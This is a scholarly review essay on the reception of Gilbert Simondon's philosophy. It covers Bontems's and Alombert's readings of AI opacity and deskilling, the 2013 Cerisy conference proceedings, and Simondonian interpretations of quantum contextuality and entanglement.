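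Alioui, in *Penser la décroissance avec Gilbert Simondon*, takes the criticism of ecologists further. Advocates of degrowth, who want rich societies to produce and consume less, judge technologies only by their uses, and Alioui argues that this leaves them unable to influence technical progress. He thinks they also miss Simondon's distinction between information and energy. In a thermostat, for example, a tiny signal controls a large flow of heat, and a better signal can save fuel without making the room colder. But Alioui goes too far when he denies that judgements about use have any influence, as Feenberg's example of car exhausts shows.

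### Text that nobody wrote

Bontems has applied the same ideas to artificial intelligence, first in a lecture at a November 2024 conference for the centenary of Simondon's birth. In his abstract in the University of Lisbon's *Individuating Simondon* (2024), he warns that AI could have alienating consequences when governments build it into political decisions. He develops the argument in *A Inteligência Artificial à Luz das Ficções Científicas* (Bontems, 2025).

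Bontems distinguishes a person's writing from a language model's calculation. During training, the model's internal numbers are adjusted to fit the statistical patterns in a vast collection of texts. The model then computes a probable continuation of a given sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Readers can find meaning in the result even though nobody wrote it to express a thought. Bontems considers this unprecedented in human history. However, a computer in Manchester was already composing love letters in 1952, so mostly the quality and quantity of the text are new.

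He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. "Weak" opacity means that no human brain could repeat all the model's operations. "Strong" opacity, which he treats as a hypothesis, means that the model may sort the world into categories foreign to human thought. For this reason he rejects comparisons with the brain, which explain one poorly understood thing by another. He quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim.

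This caution about anthropomorphism is sound, but Bontems concludes more from it than it supports. If people understand neither brains nor language models well, they can neither assume that the two work alike nor rule it out. A model's calculating doesn't show that it works differently from a brain, since one can also describe a brain as a mass of electrical and chemical events.

Opacity is also a difficulty for Bontems's own method, genetic mechanology. The method starts from the principle by which an object works, and much of how AI models work is obscure. He replies that the opacity is only relative, because some models write out intermediate steps before they answer. He compares this to a submarine that reveals its course by surfacing now and then. But a model generates these steps the same way it generates any other text, so they do not necessarily record the calculation behind the answer.

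Bontems also points out that engineers know the general principle of the transformer, the type of network that current language models depend on. He compares this to knowing the principle that vacuum and semiconductor diodes share, and calls the resulting understanding "translucent". The comparison also shows the limits of this understanding, since knowing the principle of a diode lets someone predict what it will do in a circuit, but knowing the principle of a transformer doesn't let them predict its answer to a question about tax law. That answer depends on billions of numbers set during training.

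Bontems expects generative AI to become more transparent as it becomes more concrete. But concretization gives each part several functions, which is one reason neural networks are hard to analyze. A single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated features, so researchers can't assign it one role. They may well find ways to make models clearer, but Simondon's theory gives no reason to expect that concretization will do so.

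### The interpreting machine and scientific fictions

Bontems finds a forecast of generative AI in a course Simondon gave in 1968–69. Simondon classed machines that read printed characters among the higher information machines. An early reading machine, the optophone of 1913, turned printed letters into musical chords for blind people, at about one word a minute. Simondon imagined extending reading machines into an "interpreting machine" based on autocorrelation, which Bontems thinks describes well how a language model learns which tokens go together.

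The match between autocorrelation and a transformer is loose. Autocorrelation measures how closely a signal resembles a delayed copy of itself, which makes it useful for detecting repetition. A transformer also compares the parts of a sequence with one another, but training on other texts determines which comparisons matter. Simondon foresaw a kind of machine but not how it would work, and by his own principles, how a machine works should matter more than what kind it is.

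Bontems puts more weight on the word "interpreting" than on the mechanism. In the 1958 book, Simondon gave human beings the task of interpreting between machines. Industrial machinery had already displaced the worker who carried the tools, and Bontems suggests that AI could now displace human thought from its central place in processing meaning. His suggestion does not depend on machines thinking. Pierre de Latil, whose 1953 book on cybernetics Simondon used, had written that a calculating machine does not think but can spare people the need to think, as a car spares them the need to walk. Two things that work differently can fill the same place in society and may then affect it in similar ways.

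If officials rely on a system whose reasons nobody can follow, citizens can't contest the resulting decisions in the usual way, by examining the grounds for them. Bontems draws on the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who used "intellectronics" in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) for the technology of amplifying intelligence. Lem discussed the dangers of "electrocracy", in which a society lets a machine regulate it without understanding how the machine reaches its decisions. This concern doesn't depend on malice, so Simondon's criticism of the robot myth doesn't apply to it.

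Bontems draws on science fiction, although a follower of Simondon might be expected to distrust it because of its robots. He calls this use audacious but finds support for it in Simondon's 1965–66 course on imagination. In that course, Simondon says that images help people invent, and that what he calls "scientific fictions" extend a present tendency so that people can feel it as well as think about it. A good fiction can help people explore a machine's effects before engineers can fully explain the machine. Besides Lem's *Solaris*, Bontems uses *Le Littératron*, Robert Escarpit's satirical 1964 novel about a machine that produces literature. He continued this work in *Fictions scientifiques* (2025), whose subtitle is a question about what would have happened if Borges had known about AI. Polytechnique Insights also lists a current project of his, funded by France's Defence Innovation Agency,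 on how risks from algorithms and data in science might evolve.

Fiction can suggest a danger but can't show that it is likely. Lem's electrocracy is useful because its assumptions are explicit, so readers can compare them with what a particular government delegates to a machine.

Bontems approaches AI through individuation in "Simondon and Technical Individuation (What is Called AI?)", a chapter of *The Edinburgh Companion to Gilbert Simondon* (2025), edited by Andrea Bardin, Marco Ferrari and colleagues. In the article that followed the Lisbon lecture, he defines "technical individuation", which is not Simondon's term, as the technical grasp of processes of individuation. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He objects that AlphaFold predicts a protein's final structure but not how the protein folds, and that it leaves out the surroundings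 the structure needs, such as a certain acidity or a zinc atom. Since 2024 a newer version has let users include zinc and other ions, which weakens the second part of the objection. The distinction between knowing a result and knowing how it came about still holds, and it is the starting point of Simondon's philosophy.

### Alombert and the loss of skill

Anne Alombert, a philosopher at the University of Paris 8, spoke at the same University of Lisbon conference and agrees with Bontems about anthropomorphism. She argues that Simondon's criticism of the robot myth undermines the notion of "artificial intelligence", and that his objections to equating organisms with automata undermine the notion of "machine learning".

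But Alombert gives more attention to what happens to users, drawing on Bernard Stiegler. Stiegler regarded technical objects as artificial organs that can both help and harm, like a drug. People may lose a skill when a machine takes it over, a loss he called "proletarianization". Machines once took over the worker's gestures and now take over intellectual operations too. Alombert speaks of a new "technical hypnosis" and looks for remedies in open objects and in technologies that users contribute to.

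Bontems had already objected in the 2018 chapter that Stiegler stays focused on the human subject, whereas Simondon's method begins with the operations of the object. On AI, however, Alombert's approach covers a case that Bontems's handles badly. A programmer may understand transformers perfectly and still lose the ability to write a clear page after years of letting a model do it. More technical knowledge would not restore that ability. Bontems's approach better explains the harm done to someone who never uses a chatbot but whose benefits depend on an opaque system.

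Both readings assume that concepts from the 1950s and 1960s suit present machines. *AI after Simondon* (Iapaolo, Aires and Rella, 2026) reports on a panel in Milan that urged some care about this. Two speakers placed Simondon's ideas in the debates of their time about cybernetics and whether a machine could perceive. Another, Raffaele Andrea Buono, followed a single purple pixel through an image-processing network. The example seemed to illustrate transduction, but it also raised the question of whether Simondon's vocabulary describes what such a network does.

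The engineer who added the third grid to the electronic tube did so to fix a known fault, and could say what the grid was for. The builders of a neural network, by contrast, choose its architecture and training data, but the training determines most of what the parts do. Susana Aires, one of the panel's organisers, asks how schools can help pupils to understand AI and not just use what it produces. Simondon's pupils in Tours learned by building a television. Pupils today can train a small language model on a laptop and would learn from it how a transformer works, but they still could not explain why a large model gave one answer rather than another.

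## The Cerisy volume and how the reading was received

Bontems and Barthélémy held a conference at Cerisy from 5 to 15 August 2013 on how Simondon's concepts could contribute to present-day science and technology. In his introduction to *Gilbert Simondon ou l’invention du futur*, Bontems calls the conference the first large international one on Simondon. The participants came from thirteen countries, including Argentina, Japan and Tunisia, and worked in fields including astrophysics, psychotherapy and management.

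Klincksieck published the proceedings in 2016, but they are incomplete. Nine speakers, among them Pascal Chabot, Baptiste Morizot and Anne Sauvagnargues, did not submit texts, and the book leaves out the debates, which often went on late into the night. German and Brazilian colleagues had been unable to come. Bontems also regrets the absence of biologists and chemists, which is probably the most serious gap. Simondon's account of individuation begins with a crystal and goes on to living things, so the conference lacked some of the people best able to judge whether his main examples are still sound.

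### Concepts as working tools

For Bontems, using Simondon's concepts means looking for what the present could become, without assuming the future is already fixed. Several specialists in foresight joined the discussions for this reason. One of them, Thierry Gaudin, describes what he gained from reading Simondon while he was in charge of an innovation strategy.

Treating concepts as tools sets a demanding standard. Almost anything can be redescribed in Simondon's vocabulary, but a concept works as a tool only if it helps someone notice, build or predict something they otherwise would not have.

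The first of the book's seven thematic chapters is about politics, a subject that earlier readers thought foreign to Simondon, and in particular about how changes in technology affect a society's norms. Andrea Bardin treats society as metastable, meaning that an apparently settled order can still reorganise itself, and argues against modelling society on a machine or an organism. The chapter also includes Bontems's essay on energy.

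The second chapter is about whether a technical object can be beautiful in how it works as well as how it looks. Simondon called this beauty "techno-aesthetic", and thought that people appreciate it by taking part in a technical operation rather than by contemplating the result. Sébastien Bourbonnais applies the idea to digital architecture, where the designer is no longer at the centre of the process. He insists that a building still gets its meaning from its place in the world.

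The third chapter discusses technical culture at scales far from everyday experience, from molecular machines to the Herschel telescope. Sacha Loeve examines ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the molecule from which cells draw energy. A flow of protons turns one part of the enzyme, and the rotation drives the chemical reaction. Biologists call it a motor, and Loeve asks whether this analogy helps in working with the enzyme or is only a metaphor.

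### Hatchuel on design and Stiegler on images

Armand Hatchuel, a management scholar at the École des mines in Paris, held the chair in innovative design that helped pay for the conference. He is best known for C-K theory, which he developed with Benoît Weil. The theory distinguishes knowledge (K), which consists of statements that designers can already judge true or false, from concepts (C), which are descriptions of things that may or may not be possible. A bicycle that folds into a briefcase is a concept until someone finds out whether it can be made. Designers add properties to the concept, which shows them what they need to learn, and what they learn suggests further properties.

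In the Cerisy volume, Hatchuel discusses the progress of management tools and analyses concretization as a "regime of design", one organised way of designing things. This makes concretization easier to put into practice, because a company can ask what knowledge and division of work it requires. But it also weakens Simondon's claim, because if concretization is one regime among several, a company can choose another, and the tendency no longer belongs to machines alone. Management tools raise a further difficulty, because a budget works only as long as people follow it, whereas the fins of an engine cool and stiffen it because of the physics of metal and heat.

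Hatchuel and Bontems later directed a seminar on design, creation, innovation and invention at the École des mines. But Rémi Jardat, reviewing a new edition of Simondon's main thesis, wrote that management research was rediscovering Simondon only late and intermittently.

The book's fifth chapter is about information and networks. In 1962 Simondon organised a conference on the concept of information at Royaumont, where the participants included Norbert Wiener and the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. Bontems is struck by how little the conference resolved. Pablo Rodríguez discusses Deleuze's idea of "control societies", in which continuous monitoring replaces enclosed institutions such as the prison. He argues that it makes sense only in light of the new concept of information that Simondon was developing.

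The sixth chapter, on the transindividual, includes Bernard Stiegler's contribution on the "cycle of images" from Simondon's 1965–66 course on imagination. In this cycle, a living being first anticipates an object through its own movements. Perception then provides images of the object, and memory keeps them as symbols charged with feeling. When the symbols no longer fit together, invention reorganises them, often in a new object that other people can use, and the cycle starts again.

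Stiegler examines the limits of this cycle for understanding "transindividuation", his word for the process by which people come to share meanings. In his title, he asks whether the cycle is a circle or a spiral. In a spiral, what people make during one turn changes where the next begins. Stiegler's wider philosophy suggests a spiral, since he held that tools, writing and recordings store memory outside the body. A child who grows up with recorded music, for example, starts with sounds that other people have already selected and arranged. In Simondon's account, the invented object also re-enters the cycle, so the two differ mainly over whether external memory is a product of imagination or one of its conditions.

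Stiegler also uses the essay to clarify his relation to Simondon. In *The Work of Simondon*, Bardin, Carrozzini and Rodríguez (2019) say that Stiegler's view of how technology and collective life are connected owes much to Simondon. In the same chapter, the psychotherapist Jacques-Antoine Malarewicz finds a practical use for Simondon's psychology, which stresses a person's potential for the future instead of tracing personality to past trauma.

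The last chapter is about where Simondon's philosophy might go next. Philippe Durance compares Simondon's view of the future with that of the founders of French foresight, and Feenberg argues for combining concretization with social constructivism.

### The quantum chapter as a test

Quantum physics, the subject of the fourth chapter, is the hardest test of Bontems's principle. Simondon removed his discussion of quantum mechanics from the 1964 book. When a later edition restored it, Françoise Balibar added a note warning that it was out of date. Bontems and Christian de Ronde start from the mathematics of quantum theory, rather than defending the old discussion, and ask whether the idea of the preindividual helps to make sense of it. They set out this interpretation in English in their 2019 article.

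In classical physics, every object has definite properties, and probability expresses ignorance of them. A die has a one-in-six chance of showing a four only because nobody knows the details of the throw. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that the quantities in quantum theory cannot all have definite values. Suppose an experimenter can measure A together with B, or A together with C, but cannot measure B and C together. The theorem implies that A cannot always have the same value in both cases. Physicists call this *contextuality*.

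Asher Peres and David Mermin later found a short proof. It uses nine quantities belonging to a pair of particles. Each quantity gives +1 or −1 when measured. They are arranged in a three-by-three square, and the three in any row or column can be measured together. Quantum theory predicts that the results multiply to +1 in every row and in the first two columns, but to −1 in the third column. If all nine quantities had fixed values, their product would be +1 when multiplied row by row and −1 when multiplied column by column, which is impossible.

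Bontems and de Ronde respond by giving three of Simondon's terms a place in the theory:

- **Preindividual** reality is what the wave function describes. Physicists use this mathematical expression to calculate the probability of each result.
- **Phases** correspond to the different ways of writing out the same wave function, for example in terms of position or of momentum. The comparison is with the phases of matter, such as ice and water, and not with the phase of a wave. The phase determines what kind of individual can appear, such as a particle or a wave.
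- **Potentialities** are the possible results contained in the wave function. They are as real as the result that occurs, and they do not disappear when it does.

The last of these goes further than Aristotle, for whom a potential is directed towards a single outcome, as a seed is towards one kind of plant. It also goes further than Werner Heisenberg, who revived Aristotle's idea for quantum physics but still thought of potentiality as a tendency to become actual. In *Interpreting the Quantum Wave Function in Terms of 'Interacting Faculties'* (2007), de Ronde had already proposed an "ontological potentiality" that exists here and now. He compared it to a faculty, such as the ability to play the piano, which a pianist has even while sitting in silence.

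The interpretation is realist because it takes the wave function to describe something that exists whether or not anyone measures it, not just to predict results. It is not substantialist, because it does not take what exists to be a collection of things with a permanent identity and definite properties. Bontems and de Ronde suspect that Simondon could not have shown that his hypothesis was relevant to quantum physics without the Kochen–Specker theorem, which came nine years after his theses. They find his intuition more impressive for that reason.

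However, the theorem rules out less than this argument needs, because one can accept contextuality and still believe in particles. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have definite positions, and only the results of other measurements depend on the experimental arrangement. The theory is compatible with Kochen and Specker's theorem, though it requires influences that act instantly at a distance.

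One can also give up permanent identity without adopting the preindividual. De Ronde and Klarreich (2025), in *A Realist Approach to Quantum Individuality*, discuss Décio Krause, who regards quantum particles as "non-individuals". Krause helped to develop a set theory in which particles can be counted but not told apart, like euros in a bank account. Dennis Dieks instead keeps the classical notion of a particle for the situations in which it works. De Ronde and Klarreich object that both assume the theory is about particles. This may be right, but it supports any account without particles as much as it supports Simondon's.

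Another difficulty is that an experimenter who immediately repeats a measurement gets the same result, as though the other possibilities had gone. Bontems and de Ronde draw on "modal" interpretations of quantum mechanics, in which those possibilities remain in the description and could in principle affect later events. They still need to explain why the remaining possibilities don't affect the repeated measurement.

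Philosophers who work on Simondon have been more favourable. Jovićević (2022), in *Simondon and Bohm between Determinism and Indeterminism*, calls the 2019 article remarkable and agrees that Simondon's basic intuition was correct but that he presented it badly by concentrating on de Broglie and Niels Bohr. Jovićević still thinks the presentation is worth studying because it shows where Simondon fell short of his own metaphysics.

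Weinbaum (2016), in *Spooky Action at No Distance*, also uses Simondon to interpret quantum physics, starting from entanglement. Measurements on two entangled particles agree more closely than they could if each particle carried its properties with it and nothing passed between them. Weinbaum illustrates the problem with an urn of 100 balls. If 60 are wooden, 75 are red and 32 are both, then 103 balls are wooden or red, which is impossible. Statistics from entangled particles break rules of this kind, although no single sample does, because the experimenter has to measure the different properties on different pairs. Weinbaum proposes to stop assuming a population of ready-made individuals and to start with individuation, which he extends to space itself, drawing on Bergson.

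Bontems and de Ronde took up entanglement themselves in a 2021 project with Bruno Bachimont. Bachimont, Bontems and colleagues (2022) report in *Repenser l'information quantique et l'intrication à la lumière de Simondon* that they came to regard entanglement as a relation that exists before any separate particles do. On this view, a detector click is an event, and physicists are wrong to treat it as the arrival of a particle. The project also changed the interpretation's mathematical basis from Schrödinger's wave function to Heisenberg's matrices, which the group reads as measuring the intensity of potentialities.

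This change weakens the earlier argument. Quantum theory gives every yes-or-no question a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures. If these numbers are intensities rather than probabilities of definite answers, contextuality is much less puzzling, but contextuality was the main reason for bringing in the preindividual. Physicists also already use these numbers, so calling them intensities does not by itself change any prediction.

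Bontems and de Ronde presented their ideas to physicists at the Kastler Brossel Laboratory in Paris in October 2021. According to Bachimont and colleagues, the physicists were neither sceptical nor hostile, and wanted to see the work extended, especially through new experimental protocols. This is the authors' own account of their audience, but the physicists' request was a good one. So far the preindividual has provided a coherent way to talk about quantum theory, which has some value in a field with so many rival interpretations. To be a working tool, it still needs to lead to an experiment that someone would not have thought of without it.

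### Readers in French

Published reviews of the Cerisy volume are hard to find, so most evidence of its reception comes from later work by people in the same field. Barthélémy has moved furthest from Simondon. His essay in the volume traces the route from Simondon's "genetic encyclopedism", which connects the sciences by studying how things come to be, to a system of his own called "Philosophical Relativity". In an interview with Iliadis (2015), Barthélémy said that this system was already his personal project in 1989, when he discovered Simondon's work at 22. He returned to the subject in English in *From Simondon to Philosophical Relativity* (Barthélémy, 2023).

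Barthélémy's system begins with a problem about meaning. *Encyclopédisme et système de l'individuation du sens* argues that people cannot help treating the meanings they use as objects to be known, and forget that those meanings also make them who they are. His "archi-reflexive" method requires philosophers to think of themselves as individuals partly formed by meaning, not as its source. Bontems applies Simondon's concepts to telescopes and quantum theory, whereas Barthélémy first asks what a philosopher does when using any concept. That is a reasonable question to ask of people who treat concepts as tools, though the answer is harder to check against particular cases.

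Barthélémy has not given up such cases altogether. In an article on scientific imagination, Barthélémy (2025) argues that physicists got from Newton to Einstein by subtraction. They came to see absolute simultaneity, which had seemed a certainty, as a hypothesis they could do without.

Other French scholars have developed different parts of Simondon's thought. Loeve, in *Une autre manière de faire de la technologie avec et après Simondon*, proposes that the study of technology should be less a theoretical science than a techno-aesthetics, a knowledge of techniques gained through the senses. This is quite different from Bontems's laws of technical evolution. A mechanic can hear that an engine is running badly, for example, which a family tree of engines doesn't show. Xavier Guchet has connected Simondon's ethical concerns with the "empirical turn" in science and technology studies. According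 to Bardin, Carrozzini and Rodríguez, scholars in that field often cite Simondon but rarely study him on his own terms.

A criticism by the Swiss philosopher Jamil Alioui bears more directly on Bontems. In *Le symbolisme technologique de Gilbert Simondon*, Alioui (2025) complains that researchers often detach Simondon's ideas about technology from the rest of his thought before applying them to digital technology. He argues that Simondon was a philosopher of technology only because he was first a philosopher of culture, and that Simondon's two theses of 1958 were a stage on the way to his later work on invention.

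This charge applies only partly to Bontems. He has always insisted on connecting machines with individuation and culture, and Alioui cites him with approval on technical analogies. But his account of machines depends heavily on the 1958 book, and Alioui points out that Simondon took no specific interest in computers. Apart from the date, a deeper reason may be that Simondon defined a technical object by its continuing genesis. The beads of an abacus or the bits in a computer must be finished before a calculation starts, because they have to stay the same throughout it. Anyone who applies Simondon's ideas to software therefore has to explain how they cover the manipulation of fixed signs.

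### Readers abroad

Bontems surveyed the uses of Simondon in his 2018 chapter, *On the current uses of Simondon's philosophy of technology*. He found active research in Argentina, France, Germany and Italy, and attributed English-speaking readers' limited knowledge of Simondon's philosophy to the long wait for a translation of the book on machines. He divided the research into three lines. In "techno-science", researchers treat instruments as part of how scientists gain knowledge, not just as products of that knowledge. "Techno-aesthetics" has inspired many studies of industrial design. "Techno-politics" concerns the return of technology to culture and the emancipation of people and machines together. The survey is a useful overview, but Bontems helped to create the field it describes and has worked mostly on the first and third lines.

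Bardin, Carrozzini and Rodríguez give Bontems much of the credit for the growth of Simondon studies. They write that his Atelier Simondon started the field's international spread in 2008, and that the research centre Barthélémy founded in Paris in 2013 amplified it. Groups in Buenos Aires and Campinas then carried it further, and a Latin American network now links researchers in six countries. All three contributed to the Cerisy volume, and Carrozzini founded the Atelier with Bontems, so they are well informed but not impartial. There is also other evidence of interest in Latin America. A Brazilian journal translated Bontems's essay on Simondon's life and work for a special issue in 2017, and de Ronde works in Argentina.

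English-speaking readers now have *The Edinburgh Companion to Gilbert Simondon* (2025), for which Bardin and colleagues commissioned 23 chapters. Hewlett, who doubts that the theory of individuation fits stones and finished crystals, wrote on physical individuation, and Barthélémy wrote on Simondon and physics. Bontems wrote on technical individuation, and the editors placed his chapter between those on psychic and transindividual individuation. Newcomers who read the chapters in that order could easily take his term "technical individuation" for part of Simondon's original theory.
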